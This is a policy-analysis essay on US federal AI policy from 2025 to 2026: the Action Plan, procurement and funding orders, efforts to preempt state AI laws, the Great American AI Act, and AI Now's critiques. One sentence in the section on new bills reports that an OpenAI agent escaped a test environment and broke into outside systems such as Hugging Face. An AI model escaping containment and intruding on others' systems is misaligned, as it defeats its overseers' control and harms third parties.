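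Gerety was more sympathetic to the local officials who approve these projects. A finished data centre might employ 20 people, she said, but building it creates construction work, and a region that builds ten can keep crews busy for longer. Even after tax breaks, a town may receive revenue it badly needs. West replied that federal cuts to education and healthcare had helped create the budget gaps that made such offers attractive. If so, communities might accept data centres they would otherwise have turned down, even when the job figures are accurate.

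### "Woke AI" and the Pentagon

West recorded the podcast before Trump signed the procurement order, but she knew from the Action Plan roughly what it would contain. She pointed out that the Pentagon had just made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and that military uses of AI get the least outside scrutiny. She called this "deeply worrisome" in combination with the "woke AI" provision, which she said would encourage companies to build AI "wired toward racist outputs".

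She named the right companies but described the awards as grants. They were contracts worth up to $200 million each, which the Pentagon's AI office, CDAO (2025), announced on 14 July. The combination is less direct than she feared, because the order directed OMB to allow exceptions "as appropriate" for national security systems, the systems least visible to outsiders. But CDAO said the contracts also covered business systems, some of which may not qualify for an exception, and a company might well sell the same model to civilian and military customers.

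The order requires historical accuracy and does not call for racist outputs. Its definition of DEI includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". But the definition also includes the concepts of unconscious bias and systemic racism, and a vendor that breaks its contract may have to pay for the model's removal. A cautious company could therefore weaken its protections against biased answers. The pressure to do so may be mild, because a company could meet part of the neutrality requirement just by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions. West's prediction was plausible, but no order was in force when she made it, so it could not yet be tested.

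Kit Walsh of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, made a more precise objection to the Action Plan in a statement that Iyer reprinted, arguing that the government can choose what it buys but can't punish companies for offering other customers ideas it dislikes. The Action Plan proposed contracting only with developers whose systems were objective. The order instead applies to the models that agencies buy, which reduces the risk of such punishment.

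### Withholding money from states

West told Defense One that the Action Plan "amounts to a workaround" of the defeated moratorium, referring to the plan's funding condition. In AGORA's copy of the plan, OMB is to work with agencies that have "AI-related discretionary funding programs". Those agencies would consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and limit funding if its rules "may hinder the effectiveness of that funding or award". The same part of the plan says Washington should leave states free to pass "prudent laws" that don't hold innovation back too much.

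Agencies choose the recipients of discretionary grants. If a state wanted to require risk assessments for hiring software and also hoped for a federal grant for AI research at its university, its legislators would have to guess whether the law might cost them the grant. The threat could deter states even if no agency ever carried it out, because a state that guessed wrong would lose the money. West called it "a significant stick to wave at states" whose budgets were already shrinking. Just Security contrasted the condition, which would reward states for inaction, with ordinary federal grants, which Congress often uses to persuade states to adopt national standards.

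A version of the policy is reasonable, since it makes little sense for Washington to pay a hospital to try out a medical AI tool that its state bans, and the Action Plan does mention regulations that "waste these funds". But the plan doesn't define "burdensome" or "prudent". Travis Hall of CDT told StateScoop that the moratorium was at least clear, whereas this was "an arbitrary standard" that could put any discretionary grant at risk. Government Technology's *Will Trump's AI Policies Kill Federal Support in Your State?* reviewed more than 400 state laws to work out which states might lose money.

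"Workaround" fairly describes the funding condition's purpose, but the condition is weaker than the moratorium. States could keep enforcing their laws and risk their grants, much as they could have turned down broadband money under Ted Cruz's revised Senate text. The condition also has a weaker legal basis, because Congress had not passed it. In one of the statements Iyer collected, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union said the president was "acting beyond any statute passed by Congress". Tech Policy Press' *Trump AI Action Plan Raises Legal Questions, Potentially Violates Constitution* adds that the condition might exceed federal spending powers, depending on how agencies applied it.

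Supporters again argued against a patchwork of state laws. The James Madison Institute (2025) urged state lawmakers to treat the Action Plan as their blueprint and quoted Trump's call for "a single federal standard, not 50 different states". Neither the funding condition nor the moratorium would have created such a standard.

On the podcast, West said the Action Plan did not specify that the threat was limited to AI-related funding, so other federal money might be at risk. She misread the plan, since both the general statement and the instruction to OMB use the term "AI-related". Her worry was still reasonable, because nobody had defined the term and the plan also called for making AI skills a core objective of education and workforce programmes, which might make an ordinary training grant AI-related. According to LawAI, the December 2025 order later directed all agencies to review their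 discretionary grants.

### The People's AI Action Plan

On 22 July, AI Now and more than 90 other organisations launched the People's AI Action Plan, a response prepared before the administration released its own plan. West told Hendrix that AI Now had co-convened the group, and a day after the launch she put its membership at over 100. The Civic Tech Field Guide's *People's AI Action Plan* (2025) gives a later figure of more than 130. The founding members included the Service Employees International Union, the American Federation of Teachers, Friends of the Earth, Public Citizen and Memphis Community Against Pollution.

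The mission statement, which the AI Now Institute published with the launch announcement, calls for AI that delivers "public well-being, shared prosperity, a sustainable future, and security for all". It also calls for stable jobs, working public institutions, safe online spaces for children, clean and affordable energy, and relief from technology monopolies. The announcement says that teachers, workers, healthcare providers, parents and the communities most affected must drive decisions about where AI is used, including decisions never to use some kinds of it. At least in principle, this addresses West's complaint about retraining.

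The People's AI Action Plan is more a statement of principles than a plan. The White House named an agency for most of its recommendations, while the coalition said that the "concrete pathways" would "live in the collective work" of its members. Some members had specific proposals ready. The Open Markets Institute's *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan* called for breaking up concentrations of power in AI, giving rivals fair access to computing power and making it easier for customers to switch cloud providers. AI Now had its own zero-trust agenda. Signing the joint statement did not mean endorsing either set of proposals.

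This vagueness probably made the coalition possible. A teachers' union, a climate group and a children's safety campaign can all oppose rules written by technology companies without agreeing on what should replace them. CDT was also a member, and Jain's praise for parts of the White House document shows how much the signatories could differ. No construction union appears among the founding members, and Hendrix observed that electricians and other building trades were excited about data centre work. A detailed policy on data centres would have made that disagreement harder to avoid.

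The mission statement does not mention state AI laws. The announcement's background section describes the moratorium critically, as an attempt to win ten years of immunity for the industry, but the coalition did not say which state laws it wanted to keep or whether Congress should set minimum federal standards.

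## Renewed attempts to override state laws, November 2025 to December 2026

On the day the White House published the Action Plan, West told Hendrix she feared that Congress could revive the moratorium, "this ludicrous proposition", in the autumn unless there was "significant pushback". In mid-November 2025 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, said Republican leaders were seeking support for a new ban on enforcing state AI laws. They hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, as Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*.

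West got the timing right, though it wasn't difficult to predict. A week after she spoke, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, publicly urged Congress to preempt state laws (Whitford, 2025, *US AI policy lead Kratsios urges Congress to preempt state laws*). Pushback mattered less than she thought, since Republicans tried again within five months of the Senate's near-unanimous vote against the moratorium.

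The defence bill was attractive because Congress passes one every year and members often add unrelated measures to it. Trump supported the attempt on social media with both the patchwork and arms-race arguments, warning that without one federal standard "China will easily catch us". Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, called the proposal a "poison pill". Check My Ads' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act*, a coalition letter that AI Now later signed, says the proposal was left out of the text that Congress released on 7 December. Four days later, Trump signed an executive order instead.

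### How the December 2025 order works

The order, which the Federal Register published as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws. The task force can argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is unlawful for some other reason. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a review naming "onerous" state laws. The review had to cover at least those that require AI models to alter truthful outputs and those that may force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.

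A state whose law appears in the review can also lose federal money. Trump told the Commerce Department to deny such states, as far as the law allows, their "non-deployment" broadband funds, which are for purposes other than building networks. Every agency also had to consider making its discretionary grants conditional on a state either not passing a conflicting law or signing a binding agreement not to enforce one while the grant lasts. Unlike the Action Plan's funding condition, this one isn't limited to AI-related programmes, so West's warning about other federal money fits the order better than it fitted the plan.

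The order also told the chair of the FTC to issue a policy statement on when the federal ban on deceptive practices preempts state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs. The theory is that a company that altered its models' answers to comply with such a state law would be deceiving its customers, which federal law forbids. Trump's example was Colorado's law against algorithmic discrimination, which he said might force models to "produce false results". The order also required the chair of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telecommunications, to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.

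None of these measures displaces a state law by itself, since an order is not a statute. The task force has to persuade a judge. An FTC policy statement sets out how the agency interprets its own statute, and a court can interpret that statute differently. The FCC can make binding rules, but only under powers Congress has given it, and it is doubtful that those cover AI models in general. Trump presented the measures as a stopgap until a national standard exists. Kratsios had been franker in July, saying the executive branch could take only "pretty niche" action.

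An order can still influence legislators who would rather not lose a grant or fight a lawsuit. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Colorado had replaced its law with a version that was easier on business. The order may not be the reason, since Governor Jared Polis already wanted Congress to override the original law.

### From the White House framework to the Great American AI Act

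Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the states' own use of AI. The White House released its legislative framework on 20 March 2026. The framework created no legal obligations, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law-firm publication, considered it likely to shape federal legislation.

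On 4 June Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Bullock reports that Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, who had opposed the moratorium, wrote that she changed course because of Mythos, an Anthropic model announced in April with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence.

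Unlike the moratorium, the draft contains federal rules. Most apply to companies with more than $500 million in revenue that develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, these companies would have to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. They would have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or injure someone. Violations could cost up to $1 million a day. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes the draft's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers death or injury to more than 50 people or over $1 billion in property damage.

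The companies would also have to hire outside auditors to judge whether their precautions were adequate. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, would license the auditors and could revoke a licence if an auditor lost its independence. Its authorised budget would be $100 million a year, compared with a current appropriation of $15 million. This partly answers West's earlier objection to relying on under-resourced auditors. But the companies would still hire their own auditors, who would be immune from claims for losses caused by a model they had audited.

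In return, the draft would bar states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, and apply general laws such as those on civil rights and consumer privacy. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, sorts the affected laws into two groups. The draft would "federalize" California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which require frontier developers to be open about catastrophic risks, and state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. The draft would simply preempt California's AB 2013, which makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on watermarking AI-generated content.

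AI Now had reason to care about AB 2013 because the law was a modest step towards the training data disclosure that its 2025 roadmap had called for. The draft's sponsors objected that the law applies to start-ups and open-source developers as well as the largest companies. That is a reasonable argument for exempting small developers, but the draft would block the state requirement for all developers.

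### The coalition letter

AI Now and more than 130 other signatories, including unions, children's safety groups and several state legislators, urged congressional leaders to reject the draft. They liked parts of it, including workforce training and transparency from the largest developers, but said Congress could pass those without a ban on state regulation. They asked Congress to "set a strong federal floor, and let the states build on it." They would consider losing state laws only if Congress offered far stronger protections in each area.

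West did not sign the letter in her own name, so it is evidence of AI Now's position more than of her exact views. It is also weak evidence of AI Now's views on SB 53 and the RAISE Act. The signatories complain that the draft would not require "a single company to actually make its product safe". Bullock points out that some of the draft's transparency provisions copy SB 53 almost word for word, so much the same criticism applies to that law. No separate AI Now statement on either state law has been found.

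The signatories say the feared patchwork of state laws "has not materialized". For frontier safety they are largely right, because the New York and Illinois transparency rules are substantially identical to California's. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican who backed the draft, still warned that "a patchwork of fifty different state laws" would leave the US behind China (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). Companies gain less from a single federal law when state laws are already similar.

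But they go too far in denying that the preemption is narrower than before. The moratorium covered the use of AI as well as its development. It would probably have blocked a state rule requiring employers to disclose their use of AI to job applicants, but such a rule should survive under the draft.

### Can development and deployment be separated?

Supporters say that under the draft, Washington would regulate how companies build models and states would regulate what happens afterwards. The coalition argues that this division does not work in practice. If a state forbids a chatbot from helping users make a biological weapon, the company has to train the model to refuse, so a rule about the chatbot's behaviour also changes how the company develops the model. In its letter, the coalition cites the companies' own safety frameworks, which it says treat filters added after training as a weak last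 line of defence.

The signatories overstate this when they call training the "only way" to prevent dangerous behaviour. A company can also block certain requests, monitor accounts or withhold a product from some markets. Their example of a lending algorithm that discriminates by race is weak because the draft preserves general civil rights laws. Their California example is stronger. When legislators there advanced AB 1064, a bill to restrict the deployment of chatbots that endanger children, critics objected that it would force companies to change how they train their models.

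Bullock, who wants federal legislation, reaches a similar conclusion by studying how courts read preemption clauses. The phrase "specifically regulating" appears in no existing preemption law, so there is no direct precedent. He expects courts to ask whether a state law has the effect of regulating AI development, rather than only whether it names AI development. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, federal law barred California from regulating how slaughterhouses operate, and the state had instead banned the sale of certain meat. The Supreme Court struck down the ban because it worked as "a command to slaughterhouses".

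By the same reasoning, a state can't avoid preemption by rewriting a training requirement as a condition of sale. The comparison isn't exact, because the meat law's preemption clause was broader and the draft expressly protects rules on activities after deployment. Bullock thinks the draft would almost certainly preempt parts of a Texas law against developing AI to produce child sexual abuse material. Idaho's chatbot safety law might or might not survive. He worries more about the laws that states would otherwise pass from 2027 to 2029, as models become more capable.

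The coalition adds that companies wouldn't need to win these cases. An attorney general with a small budget might drop a case if a rich company could spend years arguing that the law regulates development. States do sometimes take on such companies together. In August 2026, prosecutors across 47 states announced a settlement with Meta worth at least $12 billion over products they said harmed children, according to Democracy Now!'s *As Meta Agrees to $17B Settlement, Now Is the Time to Regulate* (2026). But a state defending its own AI law might be alone. On the programme, Kak repeated her view that lawsuits come too late and called for "rules of the road".

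### The case for amending the draft

Bullock considers the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but "net-negative" as written because of its preemption clause. He proposes narrowing the clause so that Congress replaces only the three state frontier safety laws, with stronger federal versions. He expects that most AI safety groups, and perhaps many children's safety groups, would then stop opposing the bill.

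The federal versions could be stronger because the Commerce Department could set minimum standards. xAI can comply with SB 53 by publishing a short, general account of its safety practices. Illinois requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for them. Bullock expects auditors to compete by being lenient, since the companies pay them. Federal licensing could prevent this if the government took the job seriously. He doubts that it would at first, because Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has generally been sceptical of AI safety concerns.

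He wants other changes too. The draft protects employees who report violations of federal law but not those who report a serious danger that is legal. It also isn't clear what happens when a company ignores the advice of an auditor it has hired. Trahan's office has indicated it may fix both problems.

The coalition and Bullock disagree mainly about what Congress would do without a deal. The coalition thinks Congress can pass the good provisions separately. But Obernolte wanted preemption and Trahan accepted it to get federal rules, so there may be too few votes to pass either preemption or the federal rules alone. Fortune's *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026), an opinion piece, warns that the dispute over state laws could derail legislation the country needs. That risk is a good reason to bargain over the preemption clause but not to accept it as it stands, because a three-year ban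 on state action is a lot to concede if the federal rules turn out to be weak.

### An administration that intervenes

The administration's actions in June 2026 are evidence against the claim that it simply deregulates. Early that month Trump signed an order creating voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, in which the National Security Agency leads the evaluation of their hacking abilities. On 12 June the administration used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. In practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model entirely, and access returned on 1 July. SB 53, by comparison, mostly requires companies to publish plans and report incidents.

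The action against Anthropic fits poorly with West's July 2025 claim that the administration was rubber-stamping the corporate interest as the national interest, because officials overrode the commercial interest of a leading AI company. But West had never said the government was absent from the industry, and the day before the action she told the Senate banking committee that a bailout of the sector was "arguably already underway". In West (2026), *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record*, she cites a $1 billion federal loan to restart a nuclear reactor that would power Microsoft's data centres, the use of federal land for construction, and government help with AI exports.

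"Bailout" overstates some of this, since the companies were still expanding and the reactor's owner is supposed to repay the loan. She is more persuasive about who bears the risk. Data centre debt is spreading through private credit funds that also hold workers' pensions and insurance money, so losses could reach people who never chose to invest in AI. She cites an estimate that a crash could destroy more than $20 trillion in household wealth. She wanted Congress to investigate federal support for the industry and did not mention preemption or state laws.

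An administration can subsidise an industry and still restrict one of its companies. Both the loans and the export action relied heavily on official discretion, and AI Now's criticism of the model reviews applies to that discretion. In August 2026 AI Now's Aya Ibrahim complained to The Dispatch that neither the framework for the reviews nor the government's evaluations were public, so people "can't scrutinize the quality or the relevance of the benchmarks", according to comments excerpted by the AI Now Institute. Later that month, according to the institute's summary of a Bloomberg article, West said that getting the rules right through concrete benchmarks mattered most for reducing risks.

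Keeping the details of a hacking test secret is defensible because they could help attackers, but that reason doesn't extend to the rules of the review, such as what counts as a failure and what follows from one. The Great American AI Act would let companies redact sensitive details from the safety plans they have to publish, and the government could do something similar. Bullock, who sees the action against Anthropic as a de facto licensing regime, also objects that the company had no due process. He and AI Now disagree about the Act, but both would prefer published rules to case-by-case decisions.

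West told CNBC in August that if AI develops as company chiefs describe, it will significantly affect the economy, people's jobs and "their sense of agency". In October she appeared on C-SPAN in a discussion with the technology policy analyst Jennifer Huddleston.

### New bills and local moratoriums

Obernolte and Trahan introduced part of their draft as a bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) lists independent assessments, mandatory safety plans and enforcement powers among the bill's provisions. The group's president, Brad Carson, had condemned the June draft for turning the floor on state AI legislation into a federal ceiling. The House sent the bill to its energy and science committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

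Senators had their own proposals. On 21 July, Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill to test frontier models before deployment, according to Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The same day, OpenAI admitted that one of its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face. Another Senate draft followed in September, and a revised text in November would let states keep stronger laws. That would bring federal policy much closer to the floor the coalition wanted. But control of Congress is due to change in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed by then.

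By August 2026, dozens of local and state governments had adopted or debated moratoriums on new data centres. These are less likely to be preempted than state laws on AI models, because Trump told his advisers not to propose preempting laws on data centre infrastructure, apart from general reforms to permits. According to the AI Now Institute's *Press* page, the institute co-hosted the People's AI Assembly in October, where New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, backed a major expansion of New York's moratorium. AI Now staff work with communities that oppose data centres, but the institute does not appear to have published a formal position on such moratoriums.
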